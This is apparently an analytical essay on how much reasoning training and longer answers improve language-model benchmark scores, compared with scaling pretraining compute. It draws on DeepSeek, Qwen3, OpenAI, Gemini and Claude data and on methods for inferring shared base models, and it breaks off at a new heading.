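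The gain also varies a lot among the benchmarks that improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 64,000-token budget gained four times as much on OTIS Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on OTIS Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, but Claude gained more on MATH Level 5. Both are competition mathematics tests, so the reversal suggests that much of the variation is noise.

The 10% figure probably overstates how widely useful reasoning is. Most benchmarks have short answers that are easy to check, and reasoning training works best on tasks like these. The charts for individual benchmarks plot scores against release date, so they don't show whether pretraining compute still predicts scores on tests such as GeoBench.

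### Weak points in the method

Reasoning models write far more before they answer, and the compute-equivalent gain does not count the extra compute this takes. In Ho and Berg's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without its extended thinking mode. Extended thinking multiplied that number by another 10 to 20. If a developer instead used nine times the pretraining compute to triple both the parameters and the training text of an ordinary model, each token would take three times as much compute, by the inference rule given earlier. The larger model would then use less compute per answer than a reasoning model that wrote ten times as many tokens. The gain also tended to rise with the token budget, so a gain of 10 applies only to the budgets tested. For Claude, Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain to longer answers.

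Other algorithmic progress could bias the result in either direction. Ho and Berg worry about an underestimate, because better methods made OpenAI's curve too steep. An overestimate is also possible, since o1 came out seven months after the first GPT-4o and OpenAI may have made improvements besides reasoning in that time. The size of this second error depends on how fast methods improve. One Epoch AI estimate, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes, is that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 1.8 in seven months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute with which any model has reached a given score. At its 60-fold annual rate, the seven-month factor would be about 11, which would account for the whole gain. But that rate comes from benchmark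 scores and counts reasoning training as progress, so subtracting it would remove part of the effect Ho and Berg set out to measure.

The curves are based on very little data. Ho and Berg found too few models to fit a curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok. Llama had no clear reasoning model at the time, and Google's Gemini had no compute estimates. Even for OpenAI, the last step requires a figure for GPT-4o's compute, and a 2026 Epoch AI table has estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-4o or o1. If GPT-4o used twice as much compute as Ho and Berg assumed, the gain is half as large.

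Small differences in scores matter too. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs and suspects that the settings differed. A ten-point difference corresponds to a factor of about 2 in compute on OpenAI's curve and nearly 7 on the 12-point slope. Ho and Berg avoid most of this problem by taking their scores from Epoch AI's own benchmark collection. In a wider comparison, Epoch AI found that most developers' reported scores were close to its own.

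The calculation becomes unstable near the top of a benchmark. o1 scored 95% on MATH Level 5, where the best score of any model is 98%. If the true ceiling is 98% rather than 100%, o1 is 3 points below it instead of 5. On a curve where ten times the compute multiplies the odds by four, as in the earlier example, that change alone more than doubles the calculated gain.

### A second check with Epoch AI's 2026 data

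The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, which avoids the ceiling of any single test. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4o (November 2024) scores 129.3 and o1 scores 142.7. GPT-4.5, which used about 18 times the compute of GPT-4, scores 137.6. A line from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (125.8) to GPT-4.5 rises by 9.4 points per tenfold increase in compute. On that line, o1's lead over GPT-4o is equivalent to about 28 times more compute. A line from the June 2023 version (121.7) gives a factor of about 12. Both factors are within Ho and Berg's range and above their central estimate, but switching from the March version to the June version more than halves the result. Both estimates also require extrapolation, because o1 scores higher than GPT-4.5. On these lines, an ordinary model would need about 10^27 FLOP to match o1, roughly three times what GPT-4.5 used.

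The table also makes it possible to compare models from different developers directly:

| Model | Type | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | Ordinary | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 |
| Phi-4 (Dec 2024) | Ordinary | 9.3 × 10^23 | 131.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | Reasoning | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.7 |
| GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | Ordinary | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Reasoning | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.1 |
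| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Reasoning | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | Reasoning | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |

R1 scored at least as well as GPT-4.5 with less than a hundredth of the compute. The original plot could not show this kind of break from the trend for o1. But Phi-4 matched Llama 3.1-405B with about a fortieth of the compute, and neither is a reasoning model. Since a model can do well for its compute without reasoning training, it would be a mistake to attribute all of R1's advantage over GPT-4.5 to that training.

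The timing of the break from the trend is clearer than its size. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI found that the best index score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for ordinary models. When o1 came out in December 2024, it scored nearly 143, while the ordinary trend was at about 134, with a 90% prediction interval reaching 139. o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, were within the interval. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so later scores can't be compared with an ordinary trend from the same period. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, which suggests that something else may have contributed.

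Neither trend includes compute. The 2026 table from Epoch AI has no compute estimates for most of the reasoning models that set records, so larger training runs may explain part of the faster rise.

Among reasoning models, differences in compute so far explain little of the variation in scores. Nine reasoning models in the Epoch AI table have compute estimates between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and their index scores range from 139.6 to 148.4. The oldest, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from April 2025, scored lowest, and the newest, Kimi K2.5 from January 2026, scored highest. Kimi K2.5 used about 20% more compute than Qwen3-235B, which corresponds to roughly one point on either of the OpenAI lines, but it scored almost nine points higher.

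## Open-weight releases built on the same base model

Models from different developers can differ in their training text and design even when their pretraining compute is about equal. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a stricter comparison because their developers often name the base model they started from. When an ordinary model and a reasoning model share a base model, their pretraining compute and data are the same, so neither can explain a difference in score.

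### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented base is DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek turned it into an ordinary assistant, V3, in December 2024, and into R1-Zero and R1 a month later. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for all of them:

| Benchmark | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (a sample of MATH) | – | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
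| GPQA Diamond | – | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | – | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | – | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | 75.9% | 68.9% | 84.0% |
| MMLU | 87.1% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 58.6% | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

R1 doubled V3's score on AIME and gained 12 points on GPQA Diamond. Based on the Llama 3.1 slope and Epoch AI's 12-point slope, matching the GPQA Diamond gain through pretraining would take about 5 to 11 times as much compute. The MMLU score barely changed, and the SWE-bench Verified score rose by only 7 points. DeepSeek explains that it did little RL on software engineering because the tests take a long time to run.

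*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed several thousand open models and found a similar split. Base models were close to the best post-trained models of similar compute on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro, but far below them on MATH Level 5. DeepSeek's scores fit that pattern on MMLU but not on MMLU-Pro, where R1 finished 20 points above the base.

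R1 also used many more tokens than an ordinary model. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it averaged 8,793 thinking tokens and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer for V3's tests, compared with 32,768 for R1. V3's AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond scores are identical in the V3 and R1 reports, so DeepSeek probably didn't retest it with the higher limit. The higher limit might have helped V3 a little, although DeepSeek had trained it to answer concisely.

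### How R1-Zero and R1 improved

R1-Zero is the simplest case because its post-training consisted of RL alone, which raised its AIME accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it further, to 86.7%. The 77.9% figure comes from the current text of DeepSeek's paper. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written a month after the release, gives 71.0% instead, which is still a gain of more than 55 points.

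Most of the improvement was on hard problems. On MATH, R1-Zero's accuracy soon reached 90 to 95% on the three easiest levels and stayed there. Its accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4, and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. Words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common in its answers. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

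R1 took a less direct route:

| Stage | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| V3-Base fine-tuned on thousands of long worked solutions | 59.0% |
| RL on reasoning problems | 74.0% |
| V3-Base fine-tuned again, on 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
| Final RL | 79.8% |

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that DeepSeek started the third stage from the untouched V3-Base instead of continuing from the second-stage model. DeepSeek used the second-stage model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 others, and trained V3-Base to reproduce them. The resulting model almost matched the finished R1 on AIME without any RL of its own.

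This step needed very little compute. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, and DeepSeek went through them two or three times:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (8.6 to 12.9 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 to 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP

That is less than 0.1% of V3's pretraining compute, and it raised the base model's AIME score to almost twice V3's. The figure excludes the RL and inference used to produce the examples, but DeepSeek could reuse those examples on other models.

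### The same examples on other bases

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on the 800,000 examples, again without RL. The right ordinary model to compare each one with depends on what it was built from. DeepSeek built the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version on Qwen2.5-Math, a specialist mathematics model, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama version on a model that Meta had already post-trained. Three of the others started from general base models, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, lists scores for the ordinary assistants built on those bases. Each cell below gives the ordinary assistant's score first and DeepSeek's version's score second.

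| Base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.3% → 50.4% | 54.8% → 89.1% | 32.8% → 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.2% → 69.7% | 83.4% → 93.9% | 45.5% → 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.8% → 72.6% | 84.6% → 94.3% | 49.5% → 62.1% |

The GPQA Diamond gains of 13 to 16 points are close to R1's gain over V3. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about as much text as the 8-billion-parameter model, so by the usual rule the larger model had about 50 times the pretraining compute. Yet DeepSeek's version of the smaller model came within about 2 points of the larger model on GPQA Diamond and scored more than twice the larger model's 23.3% on AIME.

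DeepSeek also ran more than 10,000 RL updates on Qwen2.5-32B without any examples from R1, and the resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME. Models built on this one base therefore scored 19, 47 and 73%, depending entirely on what came after pretraining. The Qwen team compared RL with learning from a larger model, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on a larger model's answers and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. Training it to match a larger model's token probabilities on its own answers raised the score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. The compute spent after pretraining therefore doesn't reliably predict the gain either, at least when a stronger model is available to learn from.

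### When mid-training changes the base

DeepSeek-V3.2 is also built on V3-Base, but with at least the 6% of extra mid-training mentioned earlier. On Epoch AI's 12-point slope, 6% more compute corresponds to a negligible gain of about 0.3 points on GPQA Diamond. The content of the added text could matter much more, since mid-training can include worked reasoning. V3 and V3.2 therefore have nearly the same pretraining compute but different bases, so a difference between their scores can't be attributed to post-training alone.

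Even an unchanged base model may already have been trained on a lot of reasoning data. The Qwen team pretrained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, and in one stage of roughly 5 trillion tokens it raised the share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. Another developer could reasonably call that stage mid-training.

### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

Each Qwen3 model has two modes that use the same parameters. In thinking mode, it writes a chain of thought before answering. In non-thinking mode, the software inserts an empty thinking section and the model answers immediately. Both modes therefore share all their training, and the Qwen team tested them with the same maximum answer length. The compute estimates in the table below apply the usual rule to active parameters and 36 trillion tokens.

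| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | AIME 2025, off → on | GPQA Diamond, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.6% → 15.1% | 22.9% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9.8% → 36.8% | 28.6% → 40.1% |
| Qwen3-30B (3B active) | 6.5 × 10^23 | 21.6% → 70.9% | 54.8% → 65.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.6 × 10^23 | 19.1% → 65.6% | 41.7% → 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | 20.9% → 67.3% | 39.3% → 62.0% |
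| Qwen3-14B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 23.3% → 70.4% | 54.8% → 64.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (22B active) | 4.8 × 10^24 | 24.7% → 81.5% | 62.9% → 71.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.9 × 10^24 | 20.2% → 72.9% | 54.6% → 68.4% |

Pretraining compute is a poor predictor of benchmark scores for these releases if we don't know whether thinking mode was on. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B with thinking on scored 41 points higher than Qwen3-235B with thinking off, despite having less than a fifth of the larger model's pretraining compute.

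Pretraining compute still predicts scores fairly well within thinking mode. Among the six models that use all their parameters for every token, each increase in compute came with a higher thinking-mode score on both tests. Their GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 23 points per tenfold increase in compute with thinking on and 18 with it off. The two mixture-of-experts models don't fit this pattern. Qwen3-30B, for example, matched Qwen3-14B with about a fifth of the compute.

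The smaller models complicate this result because their scores depend partly on their teacher models. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B went through full post-training, and the others learned both modes from those two.

The benefit of thinking also depends heavily on the task. For Qwen3-235B, thinking doubled the LiveCodeBench score from 35.3% to 70.7% but added only 0.2 points on IFEval. On RULER, which tests finding information in long documents, thinking lowered the average from 95.0 to 92.2. The Qwen team suspects that the chain of thought interferes with retrieval. Thinking also can't add much when a model already scores near the maximum. In one task in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), thinking raised Qwen3-32B's exact matches from 96.1% to 97.6%.

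The Qwen team added Qwen3's non-thinking mode by fine-tuning a model that had already been through RL. Comparing the two modes therefore measures what a reasoning model gains from its chain of thought, not what it gained from RL. The closest figure for the gain from RL is Qwen3-235B's rise on AIME 2024 from 70.1% to 85.1% over 170 RL updates. Before those updates, the model had already trained on long solutions written by QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model.

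Results for the newer Qwen3.5 family are more mixed. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* tested these models on questions about three-dimensional scenes in images.

 In this 2026 paper, thinking raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score from 53.4 to 67.0 but lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's from 58.6 to 54.0.

### How much of the gain survives

V3's post-training drew on a reasoning model, so V3 is not a clean control for R1. DeepSeek generated reasoning data with an internal version of R1, used that data in training specialist models, and then trained V3 on those models' best answers. This probably raised V3's scores, so the 41-point gap between V3 and R1 on AIME 2024 likely understates the effect of reasoning training.

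Measuring from the base model has the opposite problem, because a base model has not learned to present answers in the form a grader expects and can lose points on problems it has solved. R1-Zero started at about 78% on MATH level 4, so formatting spoiled at most roughly 22% of its answers there. If the same limit applied to AIME, correcting for formatting would raise the base model's score from 15.6% to at most 20%. Formatting would then explain at most about 4 of the 62 points that R1-Zero gained, though the share of spoiled answers could be higher on AIME, where solutions are longer.

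Chance is a bigger problem for small differences. AIME has only 30 problems a year across its two papers. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) repeatedly tested DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose scores ranged from 60 to 80% on AIME 2024, from 43 to 70% on AIME 2025 and from 62 to 76% on GPQA Diamond. On AIME 2024, the standard deviation between runs was about 6 points, so two single runs of the same model could easily differ by 10. DeepSeek averaged 64 runs for R1 and 16 for V3, which reduces this noise to about 1 or 2 points, but averaging doesn't remove differences in test settings. The paper's GPQA Diamond runs averaged about 67%, 5 points above DeepSeek's figure for the same model, which is a large discrepancy relative to a gain of 12 or 13 points.

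The AIME gain also appears on newer problems. AIME 2024 took place before DeepSeek stopped collecting text for V3-Base, and DeepSeek acknowledges that its filters could miss reworded test questions. On 15 problems from AIME 2025, which came out after R1, DeepSeek measured 75% for R1 and 22% for V3. On the full set, the Qwen team measured 70.0% for R1 and 28.8% for V3, the same 41-point gap as on AIME 2024.

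Some Qwen bases improve under RL even when the rewards are meaningless, so a higher score after RL on such a base does not show that the model learned from being told which answers were correct. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B doesn't rule this out. After RL, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary version. The base is unlikely to have seen a reasoning model's outputs because it was released before o1, but the experiment had no comparison run with meaningless rewards. This doubt applies less to the gains on DeepSeek-V3-Base and Llama 3.1-8B, because neither is a Qwen base and the Llama version was trained without rewards. The Qwen scores still rose with no additional pretraining, whatever the rewards contributed.

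## Closed releases thought to share a base model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their leading models private and seldom name the base model behind a release. When one of these models beats its predecessor, outsiders have to infer from indirect evidence whether the developer pretrained a new base, added mid-training to an old one, did more RL or let the model write longer answers.

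### Clues to a shared base

Developers' own statements are the most direct evidence, but they are often loosely worded. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* states clearly that the model is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the next version as "based on Gemini 3 Pro". This may mean that the two share a base model, but the phrase is not conclusive, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) also uses it for a small, fast model that can hardly have the flagship's parameters. For Flash-Lite, "based on" more likely means that Google trained a smaller model on the larger one's outputs, or reused its design and data.

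OpenAI discloses less about GPT‑5.2. Neither the launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), nor the safety document, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), names a base model. The safety document's few lines about training could describe almost any reasoning model.

A model's recall of dated facts is a more independent clue. Outside testers have asked a series of models when particular people died and plotted the share of correct answers against the month of death. Accuracy falls gradually towards the end of the period a model's training text covers, probably because people keep writing about a death long after it happens, so the most recent deaths have had the least coverage. The curve also has dips and bumps that depend on which text the developer collected and when. Two models with the same odd dip were probably trained on the same collection, since separate collections are unlikely to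 produce it by chance. But the curve reflects the text and not the parameters, so a larger model pretrained on the same text would probably have a similar curve.

Mid-training makes this evidence harder to interpret. A developer can train an old base on newer text and move its knowledge cutoff, the date of its latest information, by months or years, so a later cutoff is weak evidence of a new base. If a model has newer knowledge but still shows the old dip, that is better evidence that its base is old. Some people also call a refreshed model a new base, so observers can agree on how a model was trained and still disagree on whether its base is new. Post-training also affects the results, because a model that has learned to admit ignorance will guess fewer dates and get fewer right.

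The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, is another clue. A developer chooses it before pretraining, because the model learns a set of parameters for each token. A new tokenizer therefore suggests a new base model, though a developer can also adapt an old model with further training. Anthropic changed the tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 but called the model "a direct upgrade to Opus 4.6". It was the first Claude model to change tokenizers, as far as Willison could tell (*Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, 2026). The change also complicates comparisons of answer length, since the same text can take up to 1.35 times as many tokens. A 10,000-token answer from Opus 4.7 might have been about 7,400 tokens with the old tokenizer.

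An unchanged tokenizer is weak evidence that two releases share a base model, because developers often keep one for several generations. Glitch tokens, which are in the vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in the training text, can help to distinguish models that share a tokenizer. A model responds strangely to these tokens because it never learned to handle them. Researchers who compared models in the Llama family found that training with the same tokenizer on different text leads to different glitch tokens. Matching glitch tokens would therefore suggest similar pretraining text, although mid-training could teach a model to handle some of them.

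Speed and price hint at a model's size because, by the inference rule, a model with more active parameters needs more compute for each token. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input tokens as for GPT-4o's and 10 times as much for its output tokens, which Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, considers a probable sign of its size. But prices are also business decisions. Release notes reposted on Tabbit show that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, presumably without making the model smaller. Speed can also mislead, because it can stay the same when the model changes. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 responds as fast as GPT-5.4, yet OpenAI charges twice as much per token for it and apparently built it on a new base. Faster chips could explain the unchanged speed.

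### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1

The estimate of a roughly tenfold compute-equivalent gain is based on GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI has not confirmed that they share a base model, and Epoch AI calls GPT-4o only the "likely predecessor". o1 led GPT-4o by 29 points on GPQA Diamond, and it scored 95% on MATH Level 5, compared with about 49% for the first two versions of GPT-4o.

The link to o3 is weaker. Ho and Berg call it the most speculative of their OpenAI pairs and think o3 may well have come from GPT-4.1, a later ordinary model. In the recall test, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have similar curves, and the last three also seem to share newer training text from the first half of 2024. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI pretrained one base for GPT-4o, refreshed it once, and used the refreshed version for the other three. The case for o3 is mostly by elimination, since it came out between GPT-4o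 and GPT-5 and there is no other obvious candidate for its base.

Some observers argue that GPT-4o and GPT-5 must have different base models because GPT-4o could handle sound and images natively and GPT-5 could not. They find a link between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 more convincing. The difference in abilities is some evidence against a shared base, but it isn't decisive, because a developer can leave an ability out of a later release.

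Industry reporting fits the single-base account. Patel, Xie and Nishball wrote in *TPUv7* (November 2025) that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a broadly deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o. "Broadly deployed" presumably excludes GPT-4.5, which was too expensive for wide use. If OpenAI reused an older and smaller base, we would also expect GPT-5 to have used less training compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI estimates it did.

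If this account is right, OpenAI based its flagship models on one pretraining run for about 18 months. Over that period, GPQA Diamond scores rose by 40 points, from 48% for GPT-4o to 88% for GPT-5.1. On the trend across developers of 12 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, a 40-point gain would correspond to about 2,000 times more compute. The actual increase would have been one round of mid-training, whose size is unknown.

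### The dispute over GPT-5.2

Observers mostly agree that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share a base, but they are divided on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The basic facts about OpenAI's releases from this period are as follows:

| Release | Knowledge cutoff | Price per million tokens, input / output | Likely base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | $1.25 / $10 | GPT-4o's, refreshed |
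| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | Disputed |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | $2.50 / $15 | Probably GPT-5.2's |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | $5 / $30 | Probably new |

Several weak clues together suggest that GPT-5.2 has a new base model. Its knowledge cutoff moved by 11 months and its price rose by 40%. OpenAI had probably received enough newer chips to serve a larger model. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, described the GPT-5.2 series as having a new architecture. GPT-5.2's recall curve also lacks a dip in late 2023 that the earlier models share, and its recall accuracy is about half that of GPT-5.1.

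GPT-5.2's lower accuracy is odd for a better model. OpenAI may have trained it to decline when unsure, which would change the curve even if the base were the same. But the tester checked how often each model guessed, and GPT-5.2's rate had not fallen enough to support this explanation. The mid-training may also have gone badly. In a later version of the test, GPT-5.2 performed especially poorly on events between mid-2024 and mid-2025, which were before its official cutoff. Such a fault could affect an old base or a new one, so the missing dip is better evidence about the base than the overall drop is.

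The evidence against a full retraining for GPT-5.2 comes mainly from descriptions of GPT-5.5. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not fully retrained a base between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, which would rule one out for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, using GPT-5.5's code name, said, "I think of Spud as a new base, a new pre-train." The podcast CoRecursive discussed the quotation, which *GPT 6* dates to 2 April 2026. "I think of" is a strange way to state a plain fact, and some observers wondered whether OpenAI had instead done an enormous amount of RL on an existing base. GPT-5.5's new cutoff and doubled price both support the view that its base is new.

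OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.2's higher price doesn't establish whether the model shares a base model with an earlier release either. OpenAI attributes the price to the model being "more capable", not to its size. It adds that GPT-5.2 reached a given quality at a lower cost than before on several tests of multi-step work, because it needed fewer tokens.

Another conjecture is that OpenAI releases each new base with just enough RL to beat the previous model, then adds more RL in later versions. If so, new bases would be hard to spot from scores alone, because a new base with little RL would score about the same as an old one with a lot. GPT-5.4 would be near the end of one such cycle and GPT-5.5 at the start of the next, so comparing them would understate the benefit of the extra pretraining.

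### Whether frequent new bases make economic sense

Because there is so little direct evidence, some observers ask what would make sense for a developer to do. One argument for training new base models often is that serving a model costs far more than training it. In 2024, leading developers were spending billions of dollars a year on inference, while a training run near the frontier cost tens or hundreds of millions. The cost of serving a given level of capability also falls quickly, perhaps tenfold a year. A new base that is cheaper to run could therefore pay for itself within months.

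Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on inference, half of it ($250 million a month) on its main model. A replacement that costs 40% less to run saves $100 million a month. Even a replacement used for only one month is worth building if it adds less than $100 million to development costs. On these assumptions, a developer should train a new base model every two to six months.

The result depends heavily on how fast costs fall. If they fall tenfold a year, three months of progress makes a model about 44% cheaper, close to the 40% in the example. If they fall threefold a year, which is also a reasonable estimate, the model is 24% cheaper and the monthly saving drops to $60 million.

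The case for a new base every few months faces stronger objections than the arithmetic. Much of the fall in cost at a given benchmark score probably comes from better post-training, which lets a small model match a large one and which a developer can apply to a base it already has. Some of the rest came from a one-time move to servers that run large models more efficiently. Replacing a base also takes a lot of staff time, because settings tuned for the old one may not suit the new one and some abilities may get worse. The old base was the best result of many experiments, so a single new run may not beat it even with improved methods. These objections make a new base about once a year seem more likely than one every few months. Either way, an argument from incentives can't establish which base a particular release uses.

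### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

The best-documented closed pair from 2026 is Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google describes 3.1 Pro as "based on" 3 Pro, but the phrase is ambiguous, as its use for Flash-Lite shows. Google DeepMind refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for 3.1 Pro's architecture, training data, hardware and software, but gives separate details of Flash-Lite's training hardware and software. This small difference is consistent with a closer relationship between the two Pro models.

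Google tested both Pro models at the same "high" thinking setting. Their scores appear below beside those of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose base model is disputed.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro → 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 31.1% → 77.1% | 17.6% → 52.9% |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 59.2% → 85.9% | 50.8% → 65.8% |
| MCP Atlas (tasks using several tools) | 54.1% → 69.2% | 44.5% → 60.6% |
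| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.5% → 44.4% | 25.7% → 34.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.2% → 80.6% | 76.3% → 80.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.9% → 94.3% | 88.1% → 92.4% |
| MMMLU (MMLU in many languages) | 91.8% → 92.6% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The two columns give little reason to think a new base model can be recognised by its pattern of gains. Some observers hope it can, on the theory that pretraining lifts all scores a little while RL lifts a few by a lot. Both pairs have huge gains on ARC-AGI-2, solid gains on tasks with tools and almost none on MMMLU. If GPT-5.2 has a new base, its gains look much like those of a model that probably kept its old one. The flat MMMLU scores are only weak evidence that neither developer added much pretraining, because scores near 90% leave little room for improvement.

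Neither column isolates the effect of training. OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at a new "xhigh" reasoning setting and GPT-5.1 at "high", the highest each offered, so part of the gain may come from longer reasoning. Google ran both of its models at "high", but that setting may not produce the same amount of reasoning in each version, and Google didn't publish how many tokens they used. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is good evidence that ARC-AGI-2 scores can more than double within one model family, probably without a new base model.

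### Splitting the Claude 3.7 gain

The evidence for a shared base model is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet than for the Gemini pair, but the data on answer length is much better. Anthropic described 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking turned off as an "upgraded version" of 3.5 Sonnet, which Ho and Berg treat as plausible grounds for assuming a shared base. The phrase could also describe a model with a good deal of new training. If the two do share a base, comparing them can help separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of writing more.

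Anthropic offers 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on or off, using the same parameters. Ho and Berg attribute the improvement from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off to reasoning training, and the further improvement with thinking on to longer answers. They measure each improvement as a factor of pretraining compute, so the total gain is the product of the two factors. They found the two factors to be roughly equal. If the total gain were 10, for instance, two equal factors would each be about 3.2.

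Even with extended thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so part of what Ho and Berg attribute to training is also an effect of longer answers. They mention this as a source of uncertainty but do not correct for it.

Ord used the same Epoch AI data to make the correction, plotting 3.7 Sonnet's score against the number of tokens it generated at each thinking setting. With tokens on a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line. Ord then extended the line down to the number of tokens that 3.5 Sonnet used. The gap between the line and 3.5 Sonnet's score is the gain from training when answers are the same length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

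| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH Level 5, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet's. A gain of 28 points over a factor of 30 is about 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so Ord's line is approximately

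gain over 3.5 Sonnet = 6 + 19 × log₁₀(tokens ÷ 3.5 Sonnet's tokens)

When answers are the same length, the logarithm is zero and the gain is 6 points. The gain is 12 to 15 points when answers are two to three times as long, as with extended thinking off, and 34 points when they are 30 times as long. Ho and Berg's method would attribute all of the 12 to 15 points to training, leaving 19 to 22 of the 34 points, or 56 to 66%, for longer answers, compared with Ord's 82%.

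Most of the disagreement on this benchmark therefore comes from the extra tokens that 3.7 Sonnet writes with extended thinking off. Some of the rest probably comes from the difference in units, since Ho and Berg use their S-shaped curve to convert scores into compute, while Ord counts points directly.

Ord's correction is an improvement, but it relies on a line fitted to only a few points and extended below the length of 3.7 Sonnet's shortest answers. A straight line also can't hold as scores approach 0 or 100%, which matters most on OTIS Mock AIME, where 3.5 Sonnet scored close to 0%. Ord reports that with an S-shaped curve, the gain from training is still much smaller than the gain from longer answers.

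If 3.7 Sonnet had a better base than 3.5 Sonnet, some of the 6 points would come from the base, and RL would account for even less of the gain at equal length. Ord sees this as support for the main conclusion. But a better base might also make better use of long answers, so some of the 28 points could come from the base too.

### Why no split is unique

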